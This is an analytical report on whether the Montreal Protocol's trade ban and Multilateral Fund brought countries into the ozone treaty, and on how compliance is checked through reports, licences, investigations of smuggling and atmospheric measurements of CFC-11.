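Real countries are not equal, and one large country can decide the outcome. Suppose that trade with one of the ten is worth 5 to each partner instead of 1. If this large country joins, a small country gains by joining once there are five members (the large country and four small ones), instead of the seven needed when all countries are equal. If the large country stays out, at least one small country will always do better by staying out too. Even when eight of the nine small countries have joined, the last would gain eight links worth 1 each but lose the link worth 5 and bear the net cost of 4, leaving it 1 worse off.

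A large country may also lose less from the ban because it can make the chemical itself. If trade with each member is worth only 0.4 to it, joining nine others brings 3.6 in trade, which does not cover the net cost of 4. Members could still protect themselves by refusing its exports, but that would not persuade it to join. Adding a payment of 1 to the ban would persuade it, whereas the same payment without the ban would leave it 3 worse off for joining. A ban and a payment can therefore work together where neither would be enough alone.

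Trade among outsiders also makes staying out more attractive. If the outsiders in the original example had nothing to sell one another, the gain from joining would be *k* − 4, and the threshold would fall from seven other members to five. A ban therefore works best when the members include most of the important suppliers.

Inequality among countries can also make members unwilling to carry out the threat. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled climate agreements among two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffered from climate change. They found that threatening free riders with an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending largely on how much the groups differed. In some cases an embargo would have held a global agreement together, but the members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments among the members sometimes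 solved this problem.

### Why climate change is harder

Barrett credits the trade ban with only part of the ozone treaty's success. Ozone loss harms every country, and the cost of replacing CFCs was modest compared with the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes. A weaker ban might have been enough in these favourable conditions, so the Protocol's success alone cannot show how much the ban contributed.

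The Kyoto Protocol lacked these advantages. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the benefits of its cuts should exceed the costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible. But the United States declined to ratify, partly because it was worried about leakage, and Canada ratified but its emissions were 30 per cent above its target in 2005.

Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also easy to escape. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in 2008–12 had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one and cancel the penalty. Other members could also suspend its right to trade emission permits. Barrett doubts they would have suspended a large trader, because shutting out a big seller would raise the price for buyers, and shutting out a big buyer would lower it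 for sellers.

Adding a trade ban to such a treaty might not have solved the problem. Nearly all production causes greenhouse gas emissions, so a ban or border tax meant to stop leakage would have to cover a huge range of goods and treat each one according to how it was made. Two identical products from the same country can cause very different emissions, for example if only one was made with electricity from coal. For a similar reason, the ozone treaty's parties had given up on restricting goods made with CFCs. They could manage without that restriction, but Barrett thinks a climate treaty could not.

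A government could avoid these calculations with a blunt tariff on everything from non-members. The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar, a "climate club" whose members would share a carbon price and tax imports from non-members. But as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, his analysis assumes that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate, and such a promise is hard to believe. Barrett also expects outsiders to see a severe tariff as illegitimate if it supports an unfair agreement, and this could lead to a trade war. A tariff also affects only what a country exports, and according to Barrett, a government would not cut emissions across its whole economy to protect a small part of it.

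He concludes that governments should break the problem up and use trade restrictions only where they fit. In aluminium, one of his examples, twelve countries made 82 per cent of the world's supply and smelters used only two basic technologies, so a treaty could require the cleaner one. Rich countries would help poorer ones pay for it, and members would buy aluminium only from other members that met the standard. The risk of leakage would give them a reason to enforce the rule. Barrett also proposed a separate phase-out of HFCs, either in a new treaty or by amending the Montreal Protocol. The parties amended the Protocol at Kigali in 2016, though the amendment reduces HFCs in steps without eliminating them.

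## Whether the trade ban brought countries in

By 2009 every country had joined the Protocol, for several reasons. Countries outside it faced the trade ban, and developing countries that joined could get money from the Multilateral Fund. Ozone loss threatened health everywhere, and substitutes for CFCs were turning out cheaper than industry had predicted. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of these incentives, which is probably true for the membership as a whole. Individual countries' decisions are easier to explain, because some joined before any money was available, while others refused to join without it.

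### Countries that would have acted anyway

Self-interest explains the United States best. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency of what the Protocol would do for the country, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All countries follow the Protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
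| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits come from preventing illness. The agency projected that, without controls, there would be more than 5 million deaths from skin cancer and more than 25 million cases of cataract by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce these to 200,000 and 2 million. The estimated benefits depend heavily on the weight given to deaths in the distant future, and Sunstein allows that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would have gained by cutting its CFCs on its own. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found high benefits and low costs, which settled a dispute inside the Reagan administration in favour of strict controls.

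Chemical companies also came to support the Protocol. American industry began to change its position in 1986, apparently because it was making progress on substitutes. Elizabeth DeSombre, a political scientist cited in *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, found that some firms that had lobbied against the Protocol later developed lucrative substitutes. By the early 1990s they wanted stricter rules, since a phase-out removes the cheap product that a substitute has to compete with. But DeSombre also thinks industry would not have changed so much without international regulation, which would mean that the treaty partly created the companies' interest in it.

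The companies also did not know in advance which substitutes would replace CFCs. In 1989 DuPont expected alternatives without fluorocarbons, such as water-based cleaning, to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000. By 1993, according to the OECD, DuPont had raised its estimate to 49 per cent. Governments that joined in the 1980s could not have counted on these savings.

Even rich countries with the same scientific evidence disagreed about what to do. The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted to wait and learn more, and Britain worried about its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The 50 per cent cut in the original treaty was a compromise between an American proposal for 95 per cent and a European one for a freeze. Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations whom Sunstein quotes, credits the size of the cut mainly to a group of activist American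 officials who held an extreme position for months.

Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for why small countries joined. The United States used so many CFCs that its own cuts would noticeably protect the ozone layer. Jamaica or Ghana could have given up CFCs without a measurable effect on skin cancer anywhere, and they would have benefited from other countries' cuts anyway. But joining required very little of them, because they used few CFCs and Article 5 parties faced no limit on CFCs until 1999. A small incentive would have been enough, so their joining is weak evidence of how strong the ban was.

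### Paying China and India to join

China and India were the most important countries outside the protocol. In 1990 they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, and their use of CFCs was likely to grow quickly as more households could afford refrigerators. According to the OECD, both made clear that they would join only if they received enough financial help.

Representatives of sixty countries met in London in June 1990 to renegotiate the treaty. Gallagher (1992), who was there as a legal adviser to the Australian youth delegation, writes in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* that the meeting would set the pattern for later environmental negotiations between rich and poor countries. After hard bargaining, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis and formally from December 1992.

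The fund covers only the extra cost of complying with the Protocol. It might pay to convert a refrigerator factory to a new coolant, for example, but not to build the factory. Richer parties contribute according to the United Nations budget scale, and may provide up to a fifth of their share as direct aid. A committee with seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from the others approves the projects. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither can overrule the other. Three UN agencies and the World Bank help countries plan and carry out the work.

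| Period | Budget in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240, including 80 for the accession of China and India |
| 1994–96 | 510 |
| 1997–99 | 540 |
| 2027–29 | 695, of which 360 is new money and 335 is carried over |

The parties agreed on the latest budget in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The money will help phase out HCFCs and reduce HFCs.

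China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Their share of the first budget was tiny compared with what the donors had at stake. The whole budget was about 1 per cent of the $21 billion the Protocol was expected to cost the United States alone.

This sequence of demand, payment and accession is the best evidence that the fund brought countries in. It isn't conclusive, because a government that had already decided to join would have had the same reason to ask for money first. But China and India also had less to fear from the ban than most countries. The OECD argues that the threat of exclusion was not enough to sway countries with large domestic markets that could become self-sufficient in CFCs. China's consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, nearly doubled from 46,600 tonnes in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994. This broke no rule, because China's first limit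 was still five years away. India's consumption almost tripled, from 2,390 tonnes to 7,000.

Payment had drawbacks. Some countries quickly added capacity to make the chemicals to qualify for more compensation, and countries negotiated over money each time the rules were tightened. The fund also paid out slowly. By June 1997 the UN Development Programme had spent only $62 million of the $158 million in its portfolio.

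### South Korea and the threat to exports

South Korea is the usual example of a country that the ban brought in. It was rapidly becoming able to supply itself with ozone-depleting chemicals. Domestic production met 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also much higher than anything Korea could expect from the fund. But Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in February 1992.

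Korea's later treatment strengthens the case. The parties soon stopped classifying it as an Article 5 country because its consumption per person had risen above the group's limit. They restored the classification in 1994, after consumption had fallen, but Korea agreed not to draw on the fund. Money therefore seems a poor explanation for Korea's membership, although Korea may have hoped for some when it joined.

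The main threat to Korean electronics was a possible restriction on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The parties rejected it as impractical in 1993, but by then Korea had been a member for over a year. Because exporters could not be sure that the parties would reject the restriction, it may have helped to bring in an important producer even though the parties could never have enforced it.

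China's refrigerator makers felt similar pressure without any legal restriction. Their exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while those that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The Protocol's ban on refrigerators from non-parties did not begin until 1993. Foreign customers had presumably begun to avoid CFCs on their own, or expected the rules to become stricter. This pressure helped persuade China, which had joined the treaty by then, to bring forward its phase-out by five years, to 2005.

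Hardly any of this evidence comes from the officials who made the decisions. The OECD's account of Korea relies on a 1996 book by Duncan Brack and a paper about industry in East Asia, and it quotes no Korean official. It also summarises the demands of China and India without quoting either government. Brack concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to the Protocol's success in attracting members. But the negotiators later disagreed about what the ban was for. Some thought it was mainly meant to bring countries in, while others thought it was meant to stop producers from moving abroad and that wider membership was a side effect.

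Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the drafters wanted to do both. He knew their intentions first-hand, but not what other governments thought when they decided to join. Perhaps the most direct evidence from a country outside the treaty comes from Colombia, which obtained an exemption from the ban in 1992, a year before it joined. Its government took the loss of trade seriously enough to act on it.

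### Ratifications before the deadlines

If governments joined to avoid the trade ban, more of them should have ratified in 1989, just before the import ban began in January 1990, and in 1992, just before the export ban began in January 1993. The table uses the dates for individual countries in LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, a page from a database of trade-related treaties.

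| Year | Countries that ratified | Share of those still outside at the start of the year | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 28 | 14% | Treaty due to take effect in January 1989 |
| 1989 | 22 | 13% | Import ban due in January 1990 |
| 1990 | 12 | 8% | Parties agree on the fund in June |
| 1991 | 9 | 7% | Fund's first budget begins |
| 1992 | 22 | 18% | Export ban due in January 1993 |
| 1993 | 33 | 33% | Ban on listed products due in May |
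| 1994 | 16 | 24% | |
| 1995 | 5 | 10% | |

The counts may be off by a few, since LegaCarta's yearly totals for 1988 and 1991 do not match its dates. The counts also include states that inherited membership when Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. Leaving these states out lowers the figures for 1991, 1992 and 1993 to 8, 20 and 31 but does not change the pattern.

About twice as many countries ratified in each of the deadline years as in 1990 or 1991, which seems to show that the ban brought countries in. But ratifications peaked in 1993, after the export ban had begun.

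The exact dates make the second deadline look weaker still. A country becomes a party 90 days after it deposits its ratification. China, for example, deposited its ratification on 14 June 1991 and became a party on 12 September, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. To be a party when a ban began on 1 January, a country had to ratify by 3 October of the previous year. Of the 22 countries that ratified in 1989, 17 met that date. Of the 22 that ratified in 1992, only 11 did, and another 39 countries ratified in the next twelve months.

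These latecomers may have acted only when their suppliers stopped selling to them. Five countries, including Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru, ratified on 31 March 1993, the last day on which non-parties could submit data to qualify for a temporary exemption from the export ban. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some governments were watching the trade deadlines. Countries also ratify at the same time for other reasons. Seven members of the European Community ratified on 16 December 1988, a year before any ban, presumably because they had agreed to ratify together and wanted the treaty to start on time.

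The fund makes the surge of 1992 and 1993 hard to interpret. Only parties could receive its money, and governments needed time to see how it would work and to get the treaty through their legislatures. A country that began this process after the London meeting might easily have finished in 1992 or 1993. The parties also made the fund permanent in December 1992, a few weeks before the export ban, so either event could have produced the surge.

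The first deadline gives a cleaner test, because no fund existed in 1989. By LegaCarta's dates, 26 countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific had ratified before the London meeting, not counting Japan, Australia and New Zealand. They included Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and Thailand. These dates do not support the OECD's statement that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the meeting. Some of the 26 may have expected money or wanted a vote at the meeting, but no one had promised them any money.

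Membership did not rise quickly after the parties agreed on the fund, either. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1990, 27 countries ratified, compared with 16 in the next eighteen months. The fund seems to have mattered most for a few large countries, and it may have sped up ratification by the others only once it began financing projects.

The OECD thinks the fund brought in China and India, leaving so little trade outside the treaty that the ban then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country. This explanation fits China and India's long wait to join and the many ratifications that followed. It also fits the ten-country example, in which a payment lowers the number of members needed for the ban to be effective. It cannot explain why Korea, which did not rely on the fund, joined four months before India, but Korea depended on export markets that were already inside the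 treaty.

### Statistical studies

Statistical studies can compare many countries or treaties, but they have not settled whether the trade ban brought countries in. In a 2003 article, the economists Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg examined why countries cooperated under the Protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* notes that they dispute the idea that the trade provisions made the treaty more attractive to join.

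*Using Trade Provisions* itself takes a broader approach, with 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. The researchers counted each agreement's trade provisions, separated those that restrict trade from those that encourage it, and compared them with the number of countries that joined after the agreement took effect. Their basic model is

log(expected accessions) = α + β × trade provisions + γ × other features

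The other features are the agreement's age and its length in words, a proxy for its ambition. For restrictive provisions, β is 0.14. Since e^0.14 is about 1.15, each additional restrictive provision is associated with about 15 per cent more accessions. Provisions that encourage trade show no clear relationship with accessions.

The study also allows a rough comparison of trade restrictions with money and political leadership. Agreements with a funding mechanism attracted about two and a half times as many later members as those without one, and agreements that the United States had originally signed attracted nearly five times as many as those it had not. Trade restrictions were still linked to later membership when the researchers controlled for each of these features. But when they controlled for the number of original members, the estimate for an index of trade restrictions fell by more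 than half.

These results are consistent with the claim that the ban brought countries in, but they do not isolate its effect. "Restrictive provisions" include quarantine rules and information requirements that apply to parties as well as non-parties. Only 23 agreements in the data regulate imports from non-parties, and 32 regulate exports to them. Negotiators may also include restrictions mainly in agreements on problems that need worldwide membership, and those agreements might have attracted more countries even without the restrictions.

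Ordinary trade deals may have influenced membership too. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found that countries with more exposure to regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner. The effect was stronger for the 44 agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. Agreements without such clauses also had an effect, perhaps because governments did not want to risk their gains from trade.

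This is evidence about the amendments rather than the original Protocol, which 126 of the countries on LegaCarta's list had already joined when the first trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994. The threat was also broader, since a country that breaks a trade agreement can face retaliation against many kinds of goods, whereas Article 4 restricts only trade connected with the chemicals. However, Lundberg and colleagues found that ozone clauses worked about as well when the trade agreement provided no way to enforce them.

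The same study found that trade agreements without ozone clauses led countries to use more of the chemicals, though usually still within their limits. Agreements with the clauses prevented or reversed this increase for many of them. Trade policy therefore affected how far below their limits members stayed, as well as how soon they accepted new obligations.

### Whether the parties carried out the ban

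Barrett claims that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, which supports the idea that the threat alone was enough. His claim is partly true for the large outsiders. China, South Korea and India ratified between one and a half and two and a half years after the import ban began, so until then parties that applied the ban could not buy CFCs from them. But all three joined before the export ban and the ban on refrigerators and other listed products took effect, and those bans would probably have hurt them more.

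The claim is harder to defend for smaller countries. In September 1997, 24 countries with about 120 million people were still outside the Protocol. Most were newly formed states or countries at war, and none was a significant producer or consumer. The parties had confirmed in 1993 that the restrictions applied to every non-party without an exemption. The European Union kept its restrictions on trade with Taiwan until 2006.

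Exemptions such as Colombia's suggest that governments expected the parties to enforce the ban, but there is much less evidence of refusals to trade. The lack of formal trade disputes does not show that trade continued, since a supplier that knew about the ban would turn down the order.

Tuna fishing is a clearer example of countries joining after members had restricted their trade. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention limited imports of fish caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries. DeSombre found that the owners of these ships pressed their governments to join, and that Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fisheries and became members. No similar account exists for a country that the Protocol's ban had already cut off, although some of the 1993 ratifications may have had the same cause.

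### The Kigali Amendment as a comparison

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 has a trade ban that does not start until 2033. By October 2026, ten years after its adoption, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties (88 per cent) had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Ten years after the original Protocol was adopted, 87 per cent of the 187 countries that the OECD counted had joined it, and its import ban had been in force for most of that time.

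A government that cared only about the ban could have waited until 2032 to ratify the Kigali Amendment. Nearly nine-tenths of countries have already ratified it, so an agreement of this kind can apparently attract that many countries without a ban in force.

The comparison favors Kigali in some ways. Every country that ratified it already belonged to the Protocol and had officials who knew how to report data and license imports. The Multilateral Fund was also in place from the beginning, and by late 2026 it had approved first-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. The future ban may also have encouraged countries to ratify, since companies that build air-conditioner factories plan years ahead and enough countries have ratified to ensure that the ban will start on time.

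Support for earlier amendments varied. By 1997, far more countries had ratified the London Amendment, which came with a trade ban from 1993, than the Copenhagen Amendment. Copenhagen's trade ban then covered only a group of chemicals with no identified uses, so a country that stayed out lost almost no trade. This might explain why fewer countries had ratified it, but they had also had two years less to do so.

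The 2033 deadline will be a better test of the trade ban than those of 1990 and 1993, because the fund has been available throughout. If many of the 23 parties that have not ratified Kigali do so shortly before 2033, the ban will be the most likely reason.

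## Checking compliance from reports and licences

The trade ban stops applying to a country once it joins, so the other parties need a way to tell whether it is keeping to its limits. They rely mostly on government paperwork. Each party sends the Ozone Secretariat annual figures under Article 7, and since a 1997 amendment it must also license its imports and exports under Article 4B. The parties can then compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

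### Annual reports

Under Article 7, a party reports how much of each controlled substance it made, imported and exported during the year. It also reports the baseline figures used to measure its cuts. The Secretariat uses these numbers to calculate the party's production and consumption and compares them with the treaty's limits.

This check works when a government breaks its limits and admits it, as several did. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that reviews compliance. For every phase-out problem that reached the committee before 1996, the country concerned had reported the problem itself. Poland, for example, asked to import more CFCs than its limit allowed in 1994 and 1995, and the committee refused.

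But many governments sent no figures at all. In 1994 a third of the parties had not reported their data for 1992, and a year later about half had not reported for 1993. The committee had some success with the worst cases. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why their baseline data were missing. Six came, and five brought the figures or had sent them shortly before. When the committee recommended that Mauritania lose its Article 5 status, and with it access to the Multilateral Fund, Mauritania submitted its data within days.

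Victor found that the committee paid far less attention to whether the figures were right. It had the power to check them but had never tried. The Secretariat looked for implausible numbers and raised them privately with the government concerned, but its annual reports to the committee covered only missing data. Neither the Secretariat nor any party had formally questioned a country's figures.

Two corrections in 1995 show why accuracy mattered. The official classification that year put five developing countries above the Article 5 limit on consumption per person, so they stood to lose their later deadlines and their funding. Kuwait said its halon data contained a typographical error, and Lebanon disputed the population estimate used in the calculation. After the corrections, both countries fell back below the limit. The corrections may well have been honest, but the committee had advised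 that a country's own population figure must prevail over the United Nations figure, so a government could change its legal obligations by changing a number that no one would check.

There were reasons to deal with missing data first. Unreported figures can't be checked, and most developing countries had no CFC limit to break before 1999. Victor thought that poor data had not yet caused serious trouble. In *Enforcing International Law* (2000), he later described the same lack of checking across environmental treaties. Recorded compliance was still high, which he attributed largely to treaties that required little more than governments were already doing. A complete phase-out requires much more, so the incentive to misreport was bound to grow as the deadlines arrived.

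### Licences and matching figures

A licence gives officials a chance to stop a shipment at the border, whereas an annual report arrives long after the goods have moved. The 1997 amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* (1997), required each party to have a licensing system by January 2000, or within three months of the amendment taking effect for that party, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait until 2002 for methyl bromide and 2005 for HCFCs. The system must cover new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals.

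The article does not say what information a licence must contain or how many licences a country may issue. It also doesn't require a country to ask the government at the other end of a shipment whether it wants the goods. A party must tell the Secretariat that it has a licensing system and how the system works, and the Secretariat circulates a list of the parties that have done so. A country can therefore comply with the article while running a system that stops very little illegal trade.

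Comparing two countries' trade figures can reveal discrepancies that neither country's records would show alone. Suppose country A reports exporting 500 tonnes of CFC-12 to country B, but B reports importing only 300 tonnes from A. The missing 200 tonnes may have entered B illegally, or a trader may have diverted them to a third country. There are also innocent explanations. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries may record its cargo in different years, and cargo passing through a free-trade zone may appear in only one country's figures. A gap therefore justifies asking for the shipping documents, but it does not prove smuggling.

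The checks differ in what they can find:

| Breach | Annual reports | Licences | Matching exports with imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government exceeds its limit and reports the true figures | Yes | No | No |
| A firm imports gas without a licence, and the exporting country reports the sale | No | If customs officers check the cargo | Yes |
| A firm declares new gas as recycled | No | If officials check where the gas came from | Only if the exporting country recorded it as new |
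| A firm hides gas from officials in both countries | No | If customs officers search the cargo | No |
| An undeclared plant sells only at home | No | No | No |

The last case defeats all three because nothing crosses a border. Suppose that a country reports no production, imports or exports of CFC-11, while a hidden plant makes 1,000 tonnes and sells them to local foam factories. Its reported consumption is

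0 + 0 − 0 = 0

and its true consumption is 1,000 tonnes. No other country has a record of the sale, so no figure anywhere contradicts the report.

### Smuggled CFCs in the 1990s

The first large black market appeared in the mid-1990s, when the United States and the European Union stopped supplying new CFCs to their own users. Millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still ran on them. Developing countries could still make CFCs, and their output was growing, according to *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group that has investigated the trade since the mid-1990s. The later deadlines that had made the treaty acceptable to developing countries therefore created a large price difference between markets. A US tax on CFCs, which smugglers did not pay, widened the difference.

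Smugglers could exploit an exemption for recycled material. The OECD notes that the treaty does not count recycled chemicals as production, to encourage firms to reuse them. Dealers could therefore go on selling recycled CFCs after the ban on making new ones. Victor reports that American customs officers found import documents that falsely described new chemicals as recycled. Used gas that a firm has cleaned properly is hard to tell from new gas, so officers often had little evidence besides the documents.

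Traders could also exploit legal exports. Developed countries still made some CFCs for developing countries, and a trader could buy these, supposedly for a customer there, and divert them to a market where they would sell for more. Comparing export and import figures is most useful against this kind of fraud, because the exporting country has recorded a shipment that the supposed buyer's country never received.

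The United States investigated and prosecuted smugglers itself, and Victor thought the Implementation Committee was right to leave such cases alone, since it could do little to help. But the committee was already dealing with one likely source of the gas, Russia, where there was evidence of a large supply. Russia was a major producer and had not sent even estimates of some of its baseline data, despite repeated requests. In 1995 Russia and four other countries in eastern Europe formally said that they might miss their phase-out deadlines.

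Russia did not count as a developing country, so it could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, agreed to pay for projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine if the committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The committee would not approve Russia's plan without the missing baseline data, which Russia then supplied. A group of donor governments also paid, through the World Bank, to close Russia's CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

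Victor concludes that Russia changed course because of large payments and threats of trade sanctions, neither of which the treaty's own compliance procedure could provide. Closing the plants also cut off supply to every smuggler who had been buying from them, which border checks could not do, but donors can pay to close only the plants they know about.

### Smuggled HFCs in Europe

Europe now has a similar problem with HFCs. The EU limits supply by requiring companies to have quotas before they can put HFCs on its market. EIA says prices have risen tenfold since the EU began cutting supply, and the quota will fall by nearly half in 2027.

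In 2025 EIA's undercover investigators met gas sellers in Italy. One offered them HFCs, including a refrigerant called R404A, for €30 to €35 a kilogram. EIA considered this too cheap to be legal. A kilogram of R404A warms the climate as much as 3.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and quota cost about €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent at the time. The quota alone would have added about €62 to the price of each kilogram. EIA found similarly low prices among 50 advertisements on Facebook's marketplace in Poland, where R404A in refillable cylinders averaged €21 a kilogram, while companies that service cooling equipment were paying €80.

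A representative of another Italian company said that it had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year but sold between 6,000 and 7,000. He called the quota rules "impossible to control". The company and its parent reject EIA's claims. Sellers may boast to win a customer, and EIA wants governments to move away from HFCs faster, so these conversations are weaker evidence than seizures or court records. But the seller's account points to a weakness in the rules. Once HFCs are inside the EU, later sellers do not have to prove that they came in under a quota. EIA says that smugglers therefore bring the gas in through countries with weaker customs checks, often Bulgaria or Romania, and sell it across the bloc.

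Traders are also passing off new gas as recycled again. The EU has closed part of the old loophole by requiring quota for imports of reclaimed gas, but it restricts the use of new R404A more tightly than the use of reclaimed R404A, so a false label can still make new gas easier to sell.

Reported seizures in the EU rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to about 670 tonnes in 2024. As EIA acknowledges, this could mean more smuggling, better policing or both. The European industry estimated in 2022 that illegal gas might make up as much as 30 per cent of the market, but its members lose sales to smugglers and so have an interest in a high figure. Worldwide figures are even less complete. Governments have voluntarily reported more than 320 cases since April 2025, involving over 751 tonnes, according to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting*. Only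 18 countries reported cases, and the others may not have looked for smuggling or may not have reported what they found.

Under a voluntary system launched in 2006, called informal prior informed consent, officials in one country can check a planned shipment with officials in the other before it leaves. EIA counts 112 countries and the EU as users. They made 5,834 enquiries in 2023–24, covering about 250,000 tonnes of chemicals, and the system is estimated to have prevented at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade over the past decade. Matching records at this stage is better than waiting for the annual reports, because officials can still refuse the shipment. But most international trade takes place outside the system, and officials have no planned shipment to check when a smuggler never applies for a licence.

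### The talks on illegal trade

The parties have been discussing stronger checks for several years. In November 2025 they failed to finish talks on strengthening the treaty's institutions and postponed them to 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that reports on environmental negotiations. When they met in Bangkok in July 2026, they had two proposals to consider (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

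The African countries asked mainly for help. They wanted the Secretariat to study ways of tracking shipments, write standard procedures for detecting and handling illegal trade, and look into free licensing software. They also wanted the Multilateral Fund to assess what further training developing countries needed. Canada, Australia, the EU, Norway and Switzerland focused on gaps in the licensing systems. Their proposal encouraged countries to license goods in transit or for re-export, track trade in free-trade zones, and automate their checks. It also stated that licences must cover used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals. The 1997 amendment already requires this, so the sponsors presumably thought some countries were not doing it.

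China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and others agreed that licensing was important but wanted any new measures to be voluntary, because more duties would burden developing countries. The most contentious proposal was for the Secretariat to release, by 30 September each year, information on the parties that had not sent their annual data. India said that naming countries not in compliance could be seen as a punishment, and many others joined it in asking for financial and technical help instead. Experience from the 1990s gives both sides some support. Several governments produced their data when the committee called them in, but Victor thought that funding for data collection had helped developing countries much more.

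Delegates also discussed how to reconcile export figures with import figures. They were reluctant to merge the two proposals and left both for the November meeting in Kigali. The parties again discussed licensing, data reporting, information exchange and illegal trade there, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they reached no decision. They could not agree even on extra tools for countries to use voluntarily, and will return to the matter in 2027.

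## Detecting undeclared production from the air

Even when a hidden plant leaves no trace in trade records, gas escaping from the plant and its customers spreads around the world, so scientists can detect extra emissions in air thousands of kilometres away. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2007.

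### Measuring parts per trillion

Most of the researchers worked at or with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has tracked CFCs for decades. They used 12 remote sites, from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, including Mauna Loa in Hawaii, Cape Grim in Australia and Mace Head in Ireland. About once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks with air and send them to laboratories in Boulder, Colorado. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that analyse the air several times a day.

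The results are in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of CFC-11 molecules in a trillion molecules of air. In 2017 the global average was about 229 ppt. Two flasks filled together typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt, or about 0.1 per cent. To see how much the global average depended on the choice of sites, the researchers recalculated it many times from random selections of them. The yearly average was uncertain by only 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, which corresponds to emissions of 1.5 to 3 gigagrams (Gg), or 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, a year.

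Slow drift in an instrument can produce a false trend, so the team repeatedly measured reference cylinders of air. From 2010 to 2017, its readings stayed consistent to within 0.1 or 0.2 ppt, depending on the instrument. Three separate measurement systems showed the same change in CFC-11.

### Three signs of new emissions

The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 ppt a year between 2002 and 2012. Scientists had expected the decline to speed up as production ended and the bank of CFC-11 in old foam ran down, but it slowed to 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), the fact sheet that accompanied the paper, gives the expected decline for 2015–17 as 2.5 ppt a year.

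The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also grew. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air contains slightly more CFC-11 as long as emissions continue. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by scientists who advise the treaty's parties, gives the difference as 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–17. Slower mixing could have had the same effect, but the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years to explain these figures. Montzka and colleagues checked this against two other industrial gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, and found that any change in the mixing time was less than 10 per cent.

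The third sign came from Mauna Loa, where autumn winds sometimes bring polluted air from Asia. Factories and equipment in eastern Asia emit large amounts of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. Levels of these two gases at Mauna Loa had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The researchers used wind records to trace the air back 30 days and found that the samples with high readings had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia.

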